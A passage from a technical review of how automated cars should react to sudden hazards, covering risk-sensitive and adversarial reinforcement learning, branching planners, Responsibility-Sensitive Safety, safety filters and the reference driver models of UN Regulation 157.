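where $Z$ is the return and $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the value below which a share $u$ of the outcomes falls.

Lecerf began the thesis with distributional RL but later abandoned it. For each action, the network output 11 quantiles, points that divide the possible returns into equally likely portions. Lecerf hoped to see one cluster of quantiles for safe crossings and another for collisions. When the outcome was predictable, all the quantiles converged on one value, as they should. When Lecerf added random errors to the other cars' positions, the policy learned to keep clear of the uncertain area, and the quantiles still formed only one cluster.

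Lecerf then imposed a time limit so that the car could no longer avoid all risk. The estimates stopped converging. They gave no weight to collisions, although collisions were possible, and some weight to positive returns, although every reward was zero or negative. Lowering the learning rate and training for 14 million samples made the estimates worse. The error eventually exploded, and the car drove almost at random. This may be because the update rule for the best policy's return distribution is known not to guarantee convergence. Lecerf accepts that other settings might have worked, so the failure of this implementation does not rule out the approach.

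Lecerf's other objection would apply even if the estimate were perfect. Suppose a collision returns −1, a fast crossing −0.1 and a slow crossing −0.2. In a hypothetical example from the thesis, a risky and a cautious way of driving both have an average return of −0.46. If only these values occur, the risky way crashes 40% of the time and the cautious way about 33%. If training has mixed the two, crashes from both form a single cluster at −1 in the combined distribution, so they can't be traced back to either way of driving.

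CVaR can distinguish the two ways of driving if each has its own estimate, but only with a suitable $\alpha$. The worst 10% of outcomes are all crashes for both, so each has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of −1. At $\alpha=0.35$, the cautious way scores −0.94 and the risky way −1. Crashes in real traffic are far rarer than 10%, which causes the opposite problem. A crash with a probability of one in 1,000 makes up only 1% of the worst tenth of outcomes, and 11 quantiles are too coarse to represent it. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how likely a crash is before choosing how much of the distribution to learn and weigh.

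### Training against an adversary

An adversary can create difficult situations that ordinary simulated traffic rarely produces. Ma and colleagues trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while a second network disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. To keep the adversary from always using its full strength, they added a bonus of 3 points for each disturbance below this limit. Early in training, almost any disturbance upsets the car, so the adversary earns the most reward by using weak disturbances and collecting the bonus. As the policy improves, only stronger disturbances still upset the car, so the difficulty rises with the policy's skill.

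They also compared two training schedules. In the first, the policy and the adversary take turns training against each other's latest version, so the policy may learn to defeat only the adversary's latest strategy. In the second, fictitious self-play, each trains against the average of the other's past behaviour.

Only the combination of the bonus and fictitious self-play consistently improved safety. In 500 test runs per setting, the policy trained with both never crashed under extreme random disturbances or against a new adversary trained to defeat it. The researchers then changed the car's steering response and the distance between its axles. Many of the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one, while the policy trained with both crashed less often and lost only a little reward. Adversarial training can thus make a policy less safe if the contest between policy and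 adversary is badly designed.

The experiment supports adversarial training for skids and modelling errors, but it doesn't test a sudden change of belief, because the road was empty and the adversary didn't alter what the car perceived. An adversary for the left turn would choose when an oncoming driver stops yielding. Its designer would have to limit how late and how abruptly the driver may do so, or the policy would learn never to turn.

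### Planning for what the car will learn next

Lecerf's planner simulates each policy as if it would keep control until the end of the crossing. It never simulates easing off for a second, seeing what the other driver does and then deciding. A branching planner does this. It builds a tree of possible futures, one branch for each way events may develop, and plans actions along all the branches at once. The car cannot act on information it does not yet have, so any two branches $b$ and $b'$ must share the same actions until observations can tell them apart:

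$$u^{b}_k=u^{b'}_k\qquad\text{for all } k<\tau(b,b').$$

Here $u^b_k$ is the action at step $k$ on branch $b$, and $\tau(b,b')$ is the first step at which the car can tell branches $b$ and $b'$ apart. Zheng and colleagues call the part that the branches share the trunk. The planner searches for a trunk from which every branch can continue safely, executes the trunk's first action, and then rebuilds the tree with the new observation.

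Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 20 metres from the path of an oncoming vehicle, whose driver will show within a second whether they intend to yield. The car's latency is 0.5 seconds and it can brake at 7 m/s². If it holds its speed for that second, it will have 10 metres left and need 12.1 metres to stop. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² instead, it will be travelling at 8 m/s with 11 metres left, and can stop in 8.6 metres. If the driver then yields, the gentle braking will have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds. A planner that assumed the more likely outcome, that the driver would yield, would hold its speed and be unable to stop in time if the driver kept coming.

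Branching also helps with late detection, a problem no contingency policy can solve. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reactive planner cannot prevent a collision that is already unavoidable when it detects the event. The branching planner in the example starts to slow down before it detects any event.

In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, a branch's probability affects how much its comfort and delay count, but every branch must be safe, however improbable. Applied literally, this requirement brings back the freezing robot problem, because some driver could always do something extreme. A designer therefore has to leave out improbable branches or treat a question as settled at some level of confidence, such as the 95% that Zheng and colleagues use as an illustration. Even with accurate probabilities, one in 20 judgements made exactly at that threshold would be wrong. The safety guarantee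 also covers only the futures in the tree, and only up to the planning horizon unless each branch ends in a state where the car can remain safe.

Engineers can replace a hand-written list of futures with a learned model of other drivers. *CoPlanner* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates trajectories by removing noise step by step. It represents the future of all the vehicles in a scene as one shared short-term segment that splits into different long-term branches, and selects a plan whose first part suits every branch. A learned model can include behaviour an engineer would not think of, but it is least reliable for behaviour that is rare in its data, such as a driver who decides to yield and then doesn't.

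### Practising the emergency manoeuvre

The car must also be able to carry out the recovery that the policy chooses. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy to steer round an obstacle on a slippery road in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). They assumed that the tyres could grip the road with a force of about 30% of the car's weight. With that grip, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 38 metres to stop, even if it brakes without delay. Moving three metres sideways takes at least 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 21 metres. Steering is therefore the better option, but steering too sharply makes the car spin.

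Their method grades states by the worst moment that lies ahead. Let $h(x)$ be positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or has lost stability in state $x$, and negative otherwise. The value of a state is then roughly

$$V(x)=\min_{u}\max_{d}\max_{0\le t\le T}h\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $u$ is the car's best control, $d$ the worst disturbance and $T$ the time horizon. A positive value means that the car may be unable to avoid a collision or a spin, even if both are still a second away. Computing $V$ exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional test drivers.

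In training, a positive value adds to a cost that is separate from the reward. The designers set a limit on the expected cost instead of guessing the right penalty for a crash. The algorithm raises the weight on the cost while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers the weight once the policy is back within it.

Over ten random seeds in simulation, the policy always avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane. A version whose cost depended only on the present state also avoided the obstacle every time, but it completed the manoeuvre in 70% of runs and left the road or turned too far in the rest. A version with a simpler rule for adjusting the weight completed it in 90% of runs, which with ten seeds may be only one run fewer than the full policy. The researchers then tested the best policy on a production car with electronic stability control switched off. On a slippery test track at about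 15 m/s, it kept more distance from the obstacle and slid less afterwards than a conventional planner and controller.

The obstacle was stationary, and the policy received its position directly. These tests therefore show that RL can learn a difficult manoeuvre and perform it on a real car, but not that the policy can start the manoeuvre from a hand-off state, with the car already turning or accelerating towards a newly detected hazard. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to overtake race cars at the limits of tyre grip, then turns the policy's car round to face oncoming ones. This, too, trains the policy to handle the car more than to revise a belief.

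### What designers must know in advance

Researchers tested these methods on different tasks and counted different failures, so their success rates cannot be ranked. The methods can still be compared by what their designers have to know before the car starts driving.

| Method | What the designers must supply | What can still surprise the car |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency policy and planner | The driver types to simulate and the likely hand-off states | A driver who fits no type |
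| Uncertainty signal | Perception software that can tell when it is missing something | A gap that the software does not notice |
| Memory | Training traffic in which people change their minds | A reversal unlike any in training |
| Distributional or risk-sensitive RL | Enough examples of each outcome and the share of bad outcomes to weigh | A disaster too rare to appear in the estimate |
| Adversarial training | The kind and size of disturbance | A disturbance of another kind |
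| Branching planner | The possible futures and when the car will be able to tell them apart | A future missing from the tree |

In the Tempe crash, Uber's system could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road. A branching planner or a contingency planner with the same list of possibilities would not have planned for that either. Memory would have helped only if the software had passed on the woman's earlier positions, which it discarded each time it reclassified her. The system changed its classification repeatedly for several seconds before the impact, so a policy that received a signal of this uncertainty could have slowed down without knowing what she was. But its training would have had to include such changes, and the results of Grabowsky and colleagues suggest that even an accurate warning does not guarantee a good response.

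## Formal safety rules and filters that override the policy

Training can make a good reaction more likely, but it can't guarantee one every time. Some engineers therefore define an adequate reaction as one that follows a rule written in advance. The rule must prevent collisions as long as other road users stay within stated limits. Engineers can also build the rule into the car as a safety filter, which checks the policy's actions and replaces any that would break the rule.

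The best-known set of formal safety rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. No rule can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. RSS mathematically expresses five common-sense rules on hitting cars from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

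Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer proof to road testing because testing would require too much driving. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software.

### The safe following distance

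Suppose an automated car follows another car in a single lane. The car in front may suddenly brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The automated car starts to brake after a response time $\rho$, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a$ throughout that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, where $b_{\min}$ is a comfortable rate below $b_{\max}$.

From speed $v_f$, the car in front stops after $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ metres. From speed $v_r$, the automated car covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ during the response time and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then needs another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$ to stop. Once it is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, because the car in front sheds speed more quickly. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and they don't collide if the initial gap is larger than

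$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

where the subscript + means that a negative result counts as zero.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes one set of values: $\rho=0.3$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b_{\min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the automated car covers 6.1 metres before it brakes and 53.0 metres while braking. The car in front, also braking, covers 25.0 metres, so the safe distance is 34.1 metres, or about 1.7 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

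The car's whole latency counts towards $\rho$, which has to be the longest time the car will ever take to respond, not the average. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance rises to 40.4 metres. The one-second wait that Uber programmed into its test cars would also count, and adding it raises the distance to 73.4 metres.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, and the car must then make a "proper response". For $\rho$ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and when it first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the response to work. The response therefore ends without a collision, and the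 same reasoning applies to the next dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of an argument about moving systems.

When many cars are nearby, the automated car works out its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This keeps the calculation short, which matters in an emergency.

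If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap is unsafe from the start. The automated car must still respond properly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will avoid a collision. If the cars collide, the driver who cut in is responsible under RSS, and the automated car's reaction still counts as adequate if it responded properly.

The duty to avoid a crash goes further than the following-distance rule. Under this duty, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* page, a car must swerve into the next lane if an object suddenly appears in its path, even if this breaks a lane-marking rule, provided that it doesn't cause a different collision. The car may also have to brake harder than the following-distance rule requires. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car holds its speed for half a second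 before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies the following-distance rule with Hasuo's values, but the car hits the obstacle at 25 km/h. Braking at about 5.3 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

### What others can reasonably be expected to do

The proof needs limits on other people's behaviour. IEEE, an engineering association, issued standard 2846 in April 2022 to specify which limits a developer must consider. An overview by the working group, IEEE (2022), defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of a set of common scenarios. For a car following another, the quantity is how hard the car in front may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed and response time. One scenario covers road users hidden from view,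 which raises the separate question of how cautiously a car should approach.

The standard lists the quantities but leaves their values to the developer. The working group's literature review shows how widely they can vary. One study it lists found an average speed of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and another found a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere. A third entry gives 12.4 m/s for a runner, roughly the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian standing four metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.7 seconds at the first speed, 0.9 seconds at the second and 0.3 seconds at the third. If the developer chose the third speed, the car would have to drive very slowly whenever it passed people near the road, such as at a bus stop.

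At the time of the overview, IEEE found only two such assumptions in regulations. German rules let a developer assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking by the automated car above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical bounds for four of the standard's scenarios from recorded traffic.

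IEEE's working group places perception and prediction errors outside the scope of IEEE 2846, and the 2846a-2025 amendment keeps this exclusion. A developer can therefore make every assumption the standard requires about how fast a pedestrian may walk and still build a car that detects the pedestrian in the wrong place.

### Turning the rule into a filter

Hasuo explains how to put a rule like RSS around a policy that nobody can analyse, using a design called the simplex architecture. The learned policy normally drives, and a simple controller carries out only the proper response. A decision module checks the safety condition, hands control to the simple controller when the condition is about to fail, and hands it back when the condition holds again. The proof needs to cover only the decision module and the simple controller, so the policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In situations that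 no rule covers yet, the policy drives unsupervised. Waymo's on-board validation layer and the collision check on PlusAI's trucks occupy a similar position between the learned model and the vehicle.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes filters by how they change the action. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement substitutes a safe action if the policy chooses an unsafe one. Projection changes an unsafe choice to the closest safe action.

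Isele and colleagues used masking for their left turn. They trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns and had no collisions. Their filter allowed for an error of two metres in each car's detected position. However, its guarantee is weak. The chance that another car leaves its predicted region is at most $1/(2\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the safety margin measured in standard deviations of random error. In their numerical example $\kappa$ is about 7.6, so the limit is roughly 0.9% per car. The true chance may be far lower, because this limit holds for any distribution. But the example also assumes that other drivers act to protect themselves.

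Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two replacement filters in the CARLA simulator. One predicts the state that an action would lead to and overrules the action if that state is unsafe. The other permits only actions within a range around what a known safe policy would do. With either filter, the cars had no collisions during or after training, and they drove about as efficiently as with the unfiltered policy, or more so. However, the tasks were easy, namely driving straight on an empty road and avoiding other vehicles on a straight one.

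**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function $h$ measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe states. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the edge comes closer:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma h.$$

Under this condition, $h$ can approach zero but can't cross it. The filter projects the policy's action onto the set of actions that satisfy the condition by selecting the nearest one.

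Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter for motorway driving. For the car ahead, $h$ is the gap minus a safe distance like the one in RSS, but with no response time and with the same maximum braking $b$ for both cars. If the car in front may brake fully at any moment, the limit on the automated car's acceleration $u$ works out as

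$$u\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

Wang sets $\gamma$ to 3 per second inside the safe set. At 30 m/s, a car with ten metres to spare may hold its speed, one with five metres must brake at half its maximum, and one with none must brake fully. The filter intervenes gradually, while the simplex design switches all at once.

An illegal cut-in can make $h$ negative so abruptly that no available action restores the safe distance within one time step. Wang's filter then no longer requires the full safe distance to the vehicle behind and searches for the quickest feasible return to safety.

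**Online verification.** A verification filter checks whole trajectories. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff) describes a filter that computes, in each planning cycle, every position other road users could occupy over the next two seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules. The filter then looks for the trajectory closest to the policy's that avoids all those positions and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for instance far enough behind the car ahead to stop. If the search fails, the car follows the previous cycle's trajectory, which is still free of collisions because it already avoided every position the others could have reached since. The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) keeps a fail-safe trajectory in reserve in the same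 way.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff combined this idea with masking. Their filter compares each possible lane change with the sets of positions that other cars could occupy and removes unsafe lane changes. If no safe action is left, a verified fail-safe controller takes over.

Wang compared the barrier filter with this earlier one on German motorway traffic recorded by drones, using about 900 test scenes of 40 seconds each. The last two columns show results for the policies driving without a filter.

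| Policy | Collisions, filter on | Reached goal, filter on | Collisions, filter off | Reached goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never filtered | – | – | 3.07% | 83.4% |
| Trained with barrier filter | 0% | 93.2% | 29.27% | 47.7% |
| Trained with barrier filter and penalty for corrections | 0% | 88.1% | 4.33% | 90.0% |
| Krasowski and colleagues' filter | 0% | 85.7% | 23% | 60.7% |

In the first test, all the filters prevented collisions without making the cars reach their goals less often. In a second test, which used a traffic simulator where other drivers react, the unfiltered policy reached its goal in 88% of scenes and collided in 0.9%. With the barrier filter, it had no collisions but reached its goal in only 69% of scenes, or 82% if training had included the penalty. In both tests, the filter received exact positions, which no sensor provides.

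### Filtering during training or only on the road

When Wang switched the barrier filter off, the policy trained with it collided almost ten times as often as the policy trained without it. The filter had corrected every dangerous action during training, so the policy never lost reward for a crash and had no incentive to learn caution.

Wang's remedy is a penalty that subtracts 50 points for a correction as large as the car's maximum acceleration or turning rate, and proportionately less for smaller ones. The policy then learns to propose actions that need little correcting, and its collision rate without the filter falls from 29% to 4%. Others use the same idea. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, penalise the policy whenever a rule-based emergency brake overrides it during a left turn across traffic. Zoon trained policies on invented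 experiences of overruled actions, or with an altered training objective.

A developer can instead train the policy without a filter and add one only when the car drives on real roads. The policy then learns some caution from simulated crashes, but it has never driven with a filter that overrides it. If the filter forces a hard stop halfway through a turn, the policy gets control back in a state it may never have practised. Lecerf and colleagues found this hand-off problem with their contingency policy.

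*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the filter in both training and deployment. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so that every action the policy takes has a safe effect, and proves that with enough training this doesn't lower performance if the filter is permissive enough. Intuitively, a filter that never blocks the best safe policy can't make that policy worse. The theorem covers the policy and filter together. It gives no assurance about the policy alone, which has to respond without help when the filter overlooks an object. Wang switched the filter off for entire drives, so 29% overstates the danger of a brief gap in filtering. Even so, a policy that has learned to rely on its filter is a poor backup when the filter's information is wrong.

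### What the proof assumes

The argument for a filter has four premises:

1. Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
2. The car brakes and steers as its model predicts, within the assumed response time.
3. The filter's estimate of the surroundings is correct, or wrong by no more than a known margin.
4. The car had a safe action available one step earlier.

If all four are true, the car has a safe action now, and taking it prevents a collision that would be the car's fault.

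Drivers sometimes break the assumed limits. For example, a lorry that hits a stationary vehicle stops faster than it could by braking, and the car behind may have allowed only for braking. The vehicle model can also fail on ice, where a car can't brake at 4 m/s². *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to avoid both failures and states where its learned model of the motion is unreliable. The filter reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with established safe-RL methods, but the tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated robot walk.

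The proof holds when a sudden perceived change comes from a change in the world that stays within the assumed limits. When the car in front brakes hard, for example, the automated car's belief changes abruptly, but the filter has already kept enough distance for hard braking. The proof fails when the car first detects something that was already there, or when the system corrects its own mistake, because the filter checked its earlier actions against a false estimate.

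Uber's log from Tempe shows how this would happen. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system placed the woman outside the car's lane or expected her to stay out of it. Suppose an RSS filter had used those predictions, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 7 m/s². At 44 mph (71 km/h), it would have required a gap of 41 metres to a stationary obstacle. When the system first placed her partly in the lane, she was about 29 metres away. The filter would have found no problem until the gap was already 12 metres too short for the proper response to be sure to work.

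The reserve trajectory would not have helped either. The filter would have verified it against the old prediction, so the trajectory could have passed through the place where she was walking. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third. If the old belief was wrong, the car may have had no safe action one step earlier and may already be in an unavoidable collision state. Wang and Althoff suggest using an emergency planner when verification fails, to make the collision less severe.

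### Allowing for errors in perception

The filter can easily account for small measurement errors. In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, suppose the sensors may overstate the gap by one metre and the leader's speed by 1 m/s. The filter must then require a measured gap of 37.6 metres instead of 34.1. Wang and Althoff similarly start their calculation from a set of possible positions for the automated car rather than a single one. Hasuo cites further work on making RSS tolerate such errors, and on using a network's confidence scores or disagreement between sensors as a warning.

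A safety margin around detected objects can't protect a pedestrian the system has failed to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely instead on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They calculate that this would let them prove that a system meets their target with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, and the mistakes are independent, both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one in a thousand of these mistakes has a cause that affects both subsystems, such as heavy spray, the joint rate is more than 30 times higher. The reduction in data therefore depends on the mistakes being independent, which is hard to show for rare events without collecting the data that the method was meant to avoid.

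Another approach is to assume less about each object. *SanDRA* (2025) puts a reachability filter around a language model that makes driving decisions. The filter predicts sets of positions that allow for errors in measurement and in the motion model, and it computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. Such sets would have made Uber's reclassifications less important. If a filter had assumed that any unidentified object could move in any direction at walking speed, its sets would have included the woman's actual path from the first detection, however the system classified her.

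This protection disappears if the filter assumes that everyone obeys the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims at "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Such a filter may not account for a pedestrian who crosses where the rules forbid it. Wang and Althoff's method drops an assumption about a vehicle once it detects a violation. The set of positions the vehicle could occupy then grows from one cycle to the next. This may invalidate the reserve trajectory too, so the filter's correction, like the policy's, can come too late.

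Larger predicted sets also make the car slower. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* notes that these sets grow with the planning horizon, so the filter has to change the plan more often. Gentler fail-safe braking needs a longer horizon, so the method uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

Runtime monitors check for signs that the filter's information has become unreliable. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, built one that doesn't need a list of objects. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into a vector, and the monitor measures its distance from the vectors of reference images showing, say, a nearby obstacle. It raises an alert if the distances over time violate a rule written in a formal language. Because the monitor bypasses the object detector,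 it might pick up something the detector missed.

The monitor's output closely matched the true state of the scene, but the tasks mainly involved robot arms handling objects. Its threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit the error rate on new ones. The limit holds only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, which may not be true during a sudden event. An alert also has to come early enough for the car to act on it.

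### How the parameters decide the verdict

The most common criticism of formal rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result depends on numbers chosen beforehand. A large value of $b_{\max}$ makes the proof cover more of what drivers really do but also makes the car more defensive. If $b_{\max}$ is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally.

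The table below applies the RSS formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart. Each row changes one of the values that Hasuo quotes.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Verdict at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's values | 34.1 m | Dangerous |
| Response time 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s | 40.4 m | Dangerous |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 16.5 m | Safe |
| Car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 25.8 m | Safe |
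| Car in front brakes at up to 10 m/s², as in the German rules | 39.1 m | Dangerous |
| Car in front may stop instantly | 59.1 m | Dangerous |

The same driving therefore passes or fails depending on the values chosen, although each row uses the same proof. The choice also affects who is to blame. Hasuo argues that RSS could give manufacturers a clear limit to their liability, since a car that kept to the rules is not responsible for a crash. A manufacturer that picked its own values would have a reason to set low limits for other people's behaviour, because any driver who exceeded them would take the blame.

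Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, and accept that these may differ between robots and human drivers and between dry roads and ice. Regulators can use recorded traffic to inform the choice, but they also have to judge how much risk is acceptable. If a regulator sets $b_{\max}$ so that 99.9% of recorded hard stops fall below it, the proof doesn't cover one hard stop in a thousand. The regulator has to weigh the crashes those stops could cause against the slower traffic that would result from a stricter limit, and the formula has no term for either.

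## The competent and careful human driver as the standard

A regulator can use human driving as the standard instead of setting an acceptable level of risk from scratch. Under this standard, a reaction is adequate if it is at least as good as a competent and careful driver's would have been in the same conflict. An assessor tests this by simulating the conflict with a reference driver model, which represents the human driver. If the model avoids the collision and the automated car doesn't, the car's reaction was inadequate.

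Comparing an ADS with a reference driver accounts for perception errors, which a formal rule leaves out. A safety filter relies on the system's own estimate of the road, which was wrong in Tempe, while the reference driver responds to what is actually there. An ADS that brakes late because it misclassified a pedestrian therefore does worse than the reference driver, and the misclassification does not excuse the delay.

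### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this standard to automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and where opposing traffic is physically separated. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

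For some conflicts, the regulation sets the required result directly and needs no driver model. The system must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left too small a gap. At up to 60 km/h, it must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. It must also avoid a slower car that cuts in at a constant forward speed, provided that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and

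$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35,$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The time to collision (TTC) counts from the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.

The right-hand side is the formula for the last moment to brake, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster than the car cutting in, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Below that threshold, the regulation does not require the system to avoid the collision, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

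In conflicts outside these cases, the system must minimise the risks at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Annex 3 of the regulation offers two models of such a driver as guidance. They apply when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and when the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the case is "preventable" and the system should avoid it too. Otherwise the case is "unpreventable", although according to the annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some of these collisions as well.

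The two labels don't reflect how severe a collision is. In an unpreventable case, an ADS that brakes hard and hits the other car at low speed gets the same label as one that never brakes. These two responses differ under the duty to minimise risk, so an assessor needs the impact speed as well as the label.

### The regulation's two simulated drivers

Performance model 1 simulates a driver who reacts after fixed delays. In a cut-in, the driver notices the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because drivers ordinarily wander that far. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), or to 0.85 g if the two cars are fully in line. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. When a car ahead brakes, the delays begin once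 its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

The delays stay the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, its side is 10 centimetres over the marking when the fixed-delay model starts to brake. At 2 m/s, the whole car has already crossed the marking by then.

Performance model 2, also called the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently before a conflict becomes urgent. It starts with the other car's sideways movement. If that car is ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car, the model sees a possible conflict when

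$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{u_{\text{lat}}}<\frac{d_{\text{lon}}+L_1+L_2}{v-u}+0.1.$$

Here $d_{\text{lat}}$ and $d_{\text{lon}}$ are the sideways and forward gaps, $u_{\text{lat}}$ is the other car's sideways speed, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the cars, and $v$ and $u$ are the forward speeds of the automated car and the other car. The left side is the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap. The right side is the time the automated car needs to pass the other car completely, plus a tenth of a second.

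The model then compares the forward gap with two distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=0.75v+\frac{v^2}{2\times4}-\frac{u^2}{2\times7}+2,\qquad d_{\text{unsafe}}=0.75v+\frac{v^2}{2\times6}-\frac{u^2}{2\times7}.$$

Both distances resemble the safe distance in RSS, except that the simulated driver doesn't accelerate during the 0.75-second response time. The planned braking rises from zero to 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable, as the gap minus a two-metre margin shrinks from the safe distance to the unsafe one. A separate calculation based on the difference in speed detects an imminent collision and raises the braking towards 6 m/s².

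Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and a car 45 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s. The TTC is nine seconds. The gap is between the unsafe distance of 32.3 metres and the safe distance of 50.9 metres, so the fuzzy model brakes at 1.7 m/s² if it also detects a possible conflict in the sideways movement. If each car is 4.5 metres long and they are 1.7 metres apart sideways, a sideways drift of 0.16 m/s is enough to meet that condition. The fixed-delay model would not brake until the gap was below ten metres.

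| | Direct cut-in requirement | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | The other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the marking | The other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The paths may meet and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.35 s | 1.15 s | 0.75 s |
| Full braking | 6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s², or 8.3 if fully in line | 6 m/s² |
| Early, gentle braking | No | No | Yes |

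### The models in real near-crashes

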